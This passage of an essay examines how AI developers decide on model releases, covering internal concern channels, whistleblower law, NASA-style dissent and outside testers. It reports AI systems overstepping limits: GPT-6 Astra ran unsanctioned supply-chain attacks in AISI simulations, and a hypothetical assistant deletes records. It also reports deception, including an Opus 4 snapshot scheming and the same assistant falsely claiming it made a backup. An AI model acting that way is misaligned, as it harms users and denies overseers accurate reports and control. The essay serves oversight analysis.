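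The last assumption suits a billing error better than a pathogen, because a company cannot average out a disaster over many launches.

If testers raise no flag, the chance of a flaw falls to 1.2%, or 10 in 865. Delaying the release is then worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 87 times the cost of waiting. The flag therefore matters most when the harm is between 3.4 and 87 times that cost. Above that range, the company should do more testing even after a clean result.

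Shortening the tests makes a clean result less reassuring. If testers are equally likely to find a flaw in each week, as assumed earlier, cutting testing from four weeks to one lowers their chance of finding it from 80% to 33%. If false alarms fall in the same way, from 10% to 2.6%, a model launched without a flag has a 3.5% chance of being flawed, about three times the chance after four weeks of testing.

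Good results on other tests should lower the estimated chance of a flaw only if those tests could have detected it. Suppose a red-team flag puts that chance at 30%, and a user trial goes well for 90% of sound models but only 45% of flawed ones. A good trial would then lower the chance to about 18%. But if the flaw is sycophancy, users may like the flawed model at least as much as a sound one, and a good trial would then give no reason to go below 30%.

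An executive can properly consider a missed launch date when deciding whether to delay, but the date has no bearing on whether the flaw exists. Asking Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer confused these two questions. NASA's displeasure made waiting worse for Thiokol, but it was not evidence about the O-rings.

An executive can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. In this example, 70% of overruled flags turn out to be false alarms. An executive who overrules two in a row has about a 50% chance of seeing both launches go well, and may conclude that the testers worry too much. NASA similarly became less concerned about O-ring damage after shuttles with damaged O-rings returned safely.

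### The case for overruling testers

Those false alarms are also the best argument for overruling testers. A company that delayed after every flag would hold up 95 sound launches to catch 40 flawed ones. Testers may get more blame for missing a flaw than for causing an unnecessary delay, which gives them a reason to flag too much. If they flagged 30% of sound launches instead of 10%, only 12% of flagged launches would be flawed, and a delay would be justified only if a flaw would do at least about eight times as much harm as the delay.

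When a release is delayed, people who would have benefited from a better model have to keep using the old one, and the developer learns less about how the new one behaves outside the laboratory. Some Google employees thought new technology should reach the public as soon as possible so that feedback could improve it. Others believed that Bard had gone through enough safety checks and was safer than rival chatbots. If they were right, launching it could have reduced harm by drawing people away from less safe ones.

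Rivals may also release a similar system even if the company withholds its own. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to the New York Times. OpenAI launched a similar chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public two years later.

If rivals would cause 80% of the same harm anyway, a delay prevents only the remaining 20%, and the total harm would have to be about 17 times the cost of waiting for the delay to be worthwhile. An executive who uses this argument should have evidence for the 80%, because a competitor's product may not have the same flaw. Each company can also point to the other as its reason not to wait.

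Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, made a more commercial version of the argument in an internal email in March 2023. He wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later, because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run and may be only weeks ahead. His argument is strongest for failures like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI mostly reversed within days, although some users may have acted on the model's advice by then. It fails when a later fix would come too late, such as after people have downloaded a model's weights or a pilot has followed a chatbot's landing instructions.

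## Channels for employees who disagree with a release

An engineer who has reported a finding, lost the argument and still thinks the launch is dangerous needs to reach somebody new. A concern channel is a route by which employees can take a safety objection to a person outside their own chain of command, who then has to consider it. Companies have several other arrangements that look similar:

- In triage, engineers rank a finding and assign it to someone. If they rate it marginal, triage is over, even if the tester thinks the rating is wrong.
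- A compliance hotline takes reports of broken rules, such as fraud or harassment, and an investigator works out whether anyone broke one.
- In formal dissent, an employee openly disputes a decision and asks a more senior manager to reconsider it.
- A public whistleblower tells the press or the public what the company is doing.

### When nobody has broken a rule

Suppose OpenAI's chief executive rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice and launches a model, as the Preparedness Framework allows. An engineer reports this to a hotline, and the investigator closes the case because nobody has broken a rule. That decision may well be correct, but it doesn't make the model any less dangerous.

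Roger Boisjoly would have had the same trouble the night before the Challenger launch. NASA's launch criteria set no limit on the joint's temperature, so he had no violation to report.

Companies have a decent reason to limit hotlines to reports of broken rules. An investigator can usually determine whether somebody falsified a test record, but people can disagree about a launch indefinitely, and at a large company somebody will object to nearly every launch. A channel for disagreement therefore has to get objections to someone who can act on them without letting every objector reopen every decision.

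### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic's published reporting policy mostly covers reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released an updated version of the reporting policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. The update added reporting channels and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic wrote its reporting policy for employees and board members, but research partners and outside evaluators can apparently use it too, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. That would help outside testers, who often see a model in the last weeks before release and have no manager at the company to complain to.

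An employee who is unsure whether something breaks the rules can start with an informal inquiry, an option added in the 2026 version. Employees can ask, for example, whether a test counts as finished without accusing anyone, so they will probably ask earlier than they would file a report.

A formal report at Anthropic normally goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who also shares the final decision on releases. Employees who want to stay anonymous can file through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and log back in to exchange messages. Anthropic promises not to retaliate. The directors usually hear about a case afterwards. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had the RSO brief them regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends.

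If the report is about the RSO's own conduct, it can go to a board member instead. This exception is sensible, but it can be hard to tell when it applies. Suppose an engineer thinks that a model needed another month of tests and that the RSO approved it by reading an unclear clause generously. The engineer's complaint could be about a breach, which goes to the RSO, or about the RSO's conduct, which can go to a board member. The RSO also interprets unclear wording, so may already have decided that there was no breach.

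AIWI also notes that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. When AIWI wrote its analysis, Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. For an engineer who objects to a launch, the bigger limitation is that the channel's strength depends on the rules behind it. Since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, there are fewer ways for a reckless launch to violate them.

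### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI comes closer to offering a real channel for concerns. An earlier version of its policy opened with a duty to report misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). The version dated 12 January 2026, which still appears to be current, separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns" and handles them differently (OpenAI, 2026).

A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red teaming or launch processes, and insufficient protection against known misuse. There is no minimum severity, so a tester could use this channel to report a convincing imitation of a radio presenter, or users' emotional dependence on a voice model. Neither falls under a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. This channel is the only published route at OpenAI that clearly accepts such findings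 before a launch.

The process runs roughly like this:

1. The employee raises the concern in ordinary meetings about research, products or launches. OpenAI prefers this because safety questions take a lot of context to evaluate.
2. If that doesn't work, or feels too uncomfortable, the employee goes to the Compliance team or its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI says it cannot get at the metadata that would identify the person.
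3. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. Their task is to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information.
4. They may conclude that this is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are handling. Otherwise, they can escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.
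5. Compliance tells the employee when the review is over.

The third step is a good idea. Compliance staff can't judge whether a classifier is strong enough, but they can find out whether the executive who approved the launch saw the test results. This check would have caught the missing recommendation at Google before the Bard launch, though it would not have helped against an executive who read everything and disagreed.

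OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable advice for most disagreements, but it is less reassuring to an employee who thinks a soundly reasoned decision will still get people hurt.

OpenAI also aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, which is odd because they are more likely to be tied to a launch date.

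OpenAI's policy bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and lets employees go to outside authorities without telling the company first. But it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. An employee can therefore be dismissed for giving a journalist or a friend at another lab a warning that could have been protected if it had gone to a regulator. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over an alleged breach of trust, staff had reason to wonder which disclosures were allowed, whatever the facts of that case.

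AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated the January version of the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had given OpenAI's leadership detailed feedback on the earlier version, so it was partly rating its own suggestions. AIWI and more than 35 signatories have also called on the other developers to publish their internal policies.

Those developers have published much less. In its 2025 frontier framework, Microsoft says employees can report concerns about the framework through its existing channels, anonymously if they like and with protection from retaliation. xAI's framework from the same year mentions protection for staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Neither document explains what happens after an employee objects.

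### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions protect "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A red-teamer who tests for bioweapon misuse would normally qualify. A designer on the voice team who overhears a disturbing recording probably would not, but older California law protects employees more generally if they report a suspected violation of law.

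A covered employee may report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't require a broken rule, so an employee can use it to report a launch that complies with every company policy.

The threshold is high, though. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control.

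The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists. If the company punishes the employee for reporting, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

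Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. These duties are useful for a danger that builds up over a year, but a company can release a model before the first monthly update is due.

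When SB 53 took effect, no federal law gave employees of private companies general protection for warning that an AI model was dangerous. Federal law protected them only if the warning also fit another category, such as a report that the company had misled investors, which the securities laws cover. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, as well as reports of lawbreaking.

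The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and its protection for reports about the AI Act was scheduled to begin in August 2026. The European AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The directive covers more people than SB 53 does, including former employees, contractors and job applicants, but it still mainly concerns breaches of law. It protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or when the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. OpenAI lists these circumstances in an appendix to its policy.

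### Two designs from engineering

NASA's formal dissent process lets people take an objection to higher management even if no one has done anything wrong. Under the agency's project management rules, someone who disagrees with a decision has three choices: agree after all, disagree but support the decision, or file a formal dissent. The objection must be well reasoned and important enough to justify a senior manager's time.

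The two sides then write one document with the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They present it jointly to the next level of management, including the separate line of technical authorities that NASA keeps for engineering and safety. If the matter is urgent, they can do this in a meeting and write it up later, as long as they also notify the level above. The dissenter gets the decision in writing and can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

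NASA's process and Microsoft's older security process both use a joint report. Microsoft used it for projects that the security advisor had refused to approve, whereas an individual engineer can start NASA's process. NASA's process would also have made the silence at the end of the Challenger call harder to mistake for consent, because each engineer would have had to choose one of three answers.

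The main weakness of formal dissent is that work may continue while managers consider it. Stop-work authority avoids this by pausing the work first. Under US rules for offshore oil and gas, every person on a facility may stop a job that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, without fear of reprisal. Whoever receives the order must comply immediately. Work resumes only after the person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that no such danger exists, and someone must record that decision in writing.

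A deckhand who sees a frayed cable can stop the job without persuading anyone that the cable will snap. Whoever wants to restart the job then has to show that it is safe. Thiokol's engineers were instead expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

Most people on a rig can recognise a frayed cable, and checking it takes minutes, whereas deciding whether a model's failure is dangerous may take days. Hundreds of people may also be able to stop a launch. Suppose 500 employees each have a 0.5% chance of halting a sound launch by mistake. If they act independently, the chance of at least one mistaken halt is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92%. If only the 20 people who tested the model can halt the launch, the chance falls to about 10%.

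### Two days before launch

Two days before the launch of a new office assistant, an engineer finds that in 4 of 60 tries it deletes the records it was asked to tidy and then tells the user that it made a backup. Hospitals are among the customers waiting for it. A reviewer rates the finding marginal because customers should have their own backups, and the product lead agrees.

Anthropic's published channel would be little use in a case like this. Deleted hospital records fall well short of the catastrophic risks in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so nobody has broken the policy. SB 53 wouldn't protect the report as a warning of catastrophic danger either. The finding clearly counts as a safety concern under OpenAI's policy. But if Compliance took as long to acknowledge it as it may take with a misconduct report, the acknowledgement would arrive as the product went live.

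A channel for objecting to a launch needs a deadline tied to the launch, which should be delayed if the objection hasn't been answered by then. A fixed limit, such as two days, doesn't work for objections raised the day before a release, because the answer could come after the release.

The objection also has to go to someone outside the product's management chain. The product lead has already decided, and the lead's manager probably has the same deadline. A head of safety would be better, provided that person didn't approve the rating. Compliance is independent of the product but can't judge the finding without help.

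A written answer to the objection takes the least effort of these requirements and is perhaps the most effective. A statement such as "We accept a 7% rate of false backup claims because hospitals keep their own copies" is uncomfortable to sign, and someone could check it by calling three hospitals before the release. If no written answer is required, the company can reject the objection simply by not replying before the release.

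The engineer will seldom need the directors. They matter when the chief executive has said no, because only they can reverse that decision. They also matter when executives control what the board hears, though a channel that depends on chance conversations is only slightly better than none. An OpenAI director, for example, learned of the GPT-4 test in India informally, reportedly from an employee.

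An engineer who disagrees with a release thinks first about protection from retaliation. Anonymity offers only limited help. If three people ran the test, the product lead can guess who complained, and an anonymous engineer can't replay the test session in a meeting. To enforce a ban on retaliation, someone has to check on the engineer's pay and projects afterwards. OpenAI says it may do this 30 to 45 days after certain misconduct investigations, but does not mention it for safety concerns.

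| Channel | Speed | Who receives the objection | Answer | Access to directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance report | No public launch deadline | RSO, or a director if it is about the RSO | Messages through the reporting service | Through the RSO's briefings, or directly about the RSO |
| OpenAI's safety concern | No deadline | Compliance, with experts | Notice that the review is over | If Compliance escalates it |
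| SB 53's internal channel | Monthly updates | Whoever the company chooses | Status and actions taken | At least quarterly |
| NASA's formal dissent | Spoken presentation if urgent | Next level of management and technical authorities | Decision in writing | Appeal as far as the head of the agency |
| Offshore stop-work authority | Immediate | Person in charge of the work | Written decision to resume | None |

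NASA's process would probably work best here if the managers were available. By Wednesday evening, the engineer and the product lead could agree on the 4 failures in 60 and narrow their dispute to whether hospitals have backups. A vice-president could then decide on Thursday, and the engineer would still have a night to appeal.

If the managers were travelling, only a stop-work rule would help. A company could combine the two by letting any tester on the product hold the launch for 48 hours after a colleague has reproduced the failure. Each finding would allow one hold, which would end early if a named executive outside the product line answered in writing. At the earlier figure of $10 million for a two-week delay, 48 hours would cost about $1.4 million. Some holds would be mistakes, but testers who misused them would lose credibility, which would probably prevent most abuse. Launches tied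 to a fixed event are a harder problem because a two-day delay might cost far more.

### From the Right to Warn to the resignations of 2026

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

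The letter asked companies to make no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. The first request came weeks after it emerged that departing OpenAI staff risked losing vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI dropped the practice. It responded to the letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial and pointing to its anonymous hotline.

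Companies and lawmakers have since met some of these demands. Reports to OpenAI's anonymous line can now reach the board's safety committee, and SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct. The last demand is still the least popular with companies, understandably, because it would let employees decide when the internal process had failed.

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that it and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads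 alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, giving his own view rather than the company's.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to a Taiwanese news report, Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly as nuclear plants do, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't become a disaster.

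OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). This reply was about safeguards, but *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) described Robinson's complaint as being about the culture rather than a missing rule.

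### What a resignation proves

The two departures do not show that a channel failed, because neither man is publicly known to have filed a concern first, and neither named a launch that went ahead despite a severe finding. Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch did not report any link between Robinson's resignation and the dismissal of the three researchers. The existing channels would also have suited the two men's complaints badly, since compliance can find out whether an executive saw a test result but can hardly investigate a company for moving too fast.

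The two men also offer different kinds of evidence. Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His forecast is plausible, but he had only limited evidence for it from his job. Robinson was describing work he had supervised through a dozen launches. His account of the rush deserves much more weight than his view of how a nuclear plant would do the same work.

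Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be mistaken. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked both companies, so it is hard to see his warning as a way to enrich himself.

The number of public resignations is weaker evidence of recklessness than it seems. Suppose a company has 300 people working on safety, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaving with a public warning if the company is careful, and a 3% chance if it is reckless. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is then about 95% at the careful company and almost 100% at the reckless one, so learning that someone has resigned barely helps to tell them apart. The expected numbers are three and nine, so nine departures would be much more worrying. Even then, one departure can prompt others, so nine may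 not reflect nine separate judgements.

Some people also leave for money, or because they are tired. After a run of departures from OpenAI's teams working on the safety of very advanced AI, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo suspected his former colleagues shared his worries, though he could not speak for all of them.

The same caution applies to interpreting why other employees stay. They may think the launches are safe, or they may be waiting for shares to vest. Some probably believe they can do more good inside the company, and sometimes they are right, because a person who resigns loses access to the next model's test results and the chance to object to its release.

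## Outside testers, regulators and courts

An employee who loses an argument about a launch still works for the people who won it. Outside testers, regulators and courts don't, and they have four different ways of making a finding count:

- They can inform the people who decide, by telling them about a failure before the release.
- They can publish, so that customers, journalists and lawmakers learn of the failure too.
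- They can withhold approval, which stops the release until they are satisfied. Only this power amounts to a veto.
- They can punish the company afterwards with fines, damages or court orders.

No outside body in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to have the power to withhold approval for an AI model's release until the developer has shown that the model is safe. Governments have that power over new medicines and airliners.

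### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside tester, advised Anthropic "against deploying" an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally". Apollo had tested the snapshot in situations where deceiving people would help it reach its goal, and it deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo thought, however, that the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

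The model's system card, published with the launch on 22 May 2025, included this advice. Anthropic explained that early versions had been too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set them up, and that further training had largely fixed this. The company released a later version and did not report a retest by Apollo.

Anthropic never released the snapshot that Apollo had advised against deploying, so it didn't strictly overrule Apollo. Anthropic had found the same fault in its own tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Apollo's advice changed anything, and no delay is publicly known. Customers had to rely on Anthropic's word that the fault was mostly gone from the released version. A developer could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to give any tester who advises against deployment several days with the final version and to let them publish a second opinion.

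### The UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release. Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model with the classifiers that block harmful cyber activity switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that switching them off showed what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. The model's attacks, which targeted software that other programs depend on, all took place in simulations and harmed nobody.

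AISI asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but Astra carried out a full attack on a project outside that task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. AISI then reran the ten scenarios most likely to cause an attack, with a plainer statement that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

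The result is harder to interpret for two reasons. Astra may have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it. It also often asked for permission and received only an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

The result still fits poorly with OpenAI's account of the launch. On 3 September, OpenAI described Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope", and in OpenAI's own decoy test Astra never attacked the decoy. Both results can be right because the tests differ. Six days later, OpenAI added an explanation of how its decoy test related to Astra's training. The best reason to have outsiders build some tests is that a model may do well on the kind its developers had in mind while training it and worse on one built by outsiders.

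OpenAI had at least some of AISI's results by the launch. Its system card included the figure given earlier, 60 out-of-scope runs in 499 (about 12%), which seems to come from a different set of scenarios or a different way of counting. The security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* discussed AISI's findings the day after the launch. AISI published its full 32-page report on 28 September, 25 days after customers began to get the model.

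AISI informed OpenAI in time, but most of the public learned the details late. There is no public sign that the results changed the launch date. OpenAI could reasonably reply that customers got Astra with its classifiers on, though the simulations did not measure how many of these attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

Some outside test results are published only after the models are released. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it with their safeguards off. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's.

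### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviews Anthropic's arguments as well as its models. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report in which it raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. METR published its assessment of that part of the report on 20 October.

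Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models could not do enough damage, but considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

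The review concerned models from July, so it came three months too late to affect their release, though it could still affect the next Risk Report. In May, METR had reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that one section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had already made the decision that the report defended, but in response it planned changes to improve the argument, and METR (2026) issued an updated review that anticipated them.

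METR's power to publish has varied with each agreement:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text | How Anthropic used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off on the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
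| Assessment of automated research, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The September terms come from METR (2026) and the November ones from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the November redactions to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. That is a decent reason, and safety may even require the redactions. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing what they rest on, much as they had to trust Anthropic before.

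METR's right to disclose the redactions was still valuable, because a company with an ordinary veto can suppress a bad review without anyone outside knowing it existed.

The November work may also have influenced Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic made its filing about meeting its threshold for automated research, but it cited the models it expected to build, so METR's opinion may have made no difference.

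In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over their risk analyses, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, too few staff and, by METR's own account, some strong social ties to people at AI companies. The lack of authority is the most serious of these problems, because Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges is somewhat too pessimistic about publicity, though. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, METR could say so publicly,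 and the company would have to explain itself to customers and investors.

### What the law requires before a release

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. A signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must do the following before it proceeds:

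1. Withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary.
2. Add safety or security measures.
3. Identify and analyse the risks again, and decide again whether they are acceptable.

This is close to a stop-ship criterion with legal backing, and it also covers models already on sale. Its weakness is that the signatory writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether it has met them. OpenAI's rule on justifying acceptable risks, covered earlier, is one example of such criteria.

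Signatories must normally let qualified outsiders evaluate the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. They send the EU's AI Office a report by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. So the office doesn't approve the launch, and it may read the developer's reasoning after people have started using the model.

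From 2 August 2026, the AI Act was due to let the European Commission act after a release by fining developers of such models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall is much stronger than any fine, unless people have already downloaded the model's weights.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million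 per violation.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but doesn't forbid a dangerous release, so it does little to restrain a company that promises little. The penalty is also small. If a two-week delay costs $10 million, the figure used earlier, the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of about 34 hours of delay.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and the 2026 amendments removed the ban. The Act now resembles SB 53. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January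 2027.

The lost clause would have given a court a direct question to answer about a release, but it would have been hard to apply because honest experts can disagree widely about the odds of a disaster.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had broken the framework, and therefore the law, by launching without them.

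OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported that month. It said those safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber capability and the ability to act alone over long periods, and that its indirect tests suggested the model lacked the second. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, though Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find it so, and said it would clarify it.

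The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have taken any public action over the release, so nobody knows which reading a court would accept.

The complaint still made OpenAI defend its interpretation in public, which an engineer with the same objection probably could not have done. But OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and ran the tests that its interpretation relied on. If ambiguity is a good defence, a company's lawyers have little reason to make the next version clearer. A legislature could change that by requiring courts to interpret unclear safety promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies.

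### The White House accord and Amodei's proposal

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

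The auditors may therefore start a month before there is a common standard to audit against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had pointed out in September that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor can check that a safety team exists and that someone signed the form, but judging whether the model was safe enough to release is a different task. The accord also gives auditors no published power to stop a launch.

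Amodei wants the government to have such a power earlier in the process. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and allowing the government to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training makes sense if the danger starts before launch, as it did when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during an evaluation.

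David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He meant that an established company was seeking rules that would suit it. The worry is fair in general, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small rival can't. Anthropic also drew criticism in October, when a draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Calvin's criticism that the draft would have overridden much state law and appeared to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

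On paper, the November plan looks less self-serving than the draft. A waiting period after each much stronger model would slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. But the details could reverse that. If officials set the bar for blocking releases so high that they could never block one, large companies would get the reputation of being regulated while facing almost no restrictions.

### California's suit against OpenAI

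On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company. The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which Bonta called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It concerns how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, not a decision to release one. A suit that Florida's attorney general filed in June addresses release more directly, accusing OpenAI and Altman of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers.

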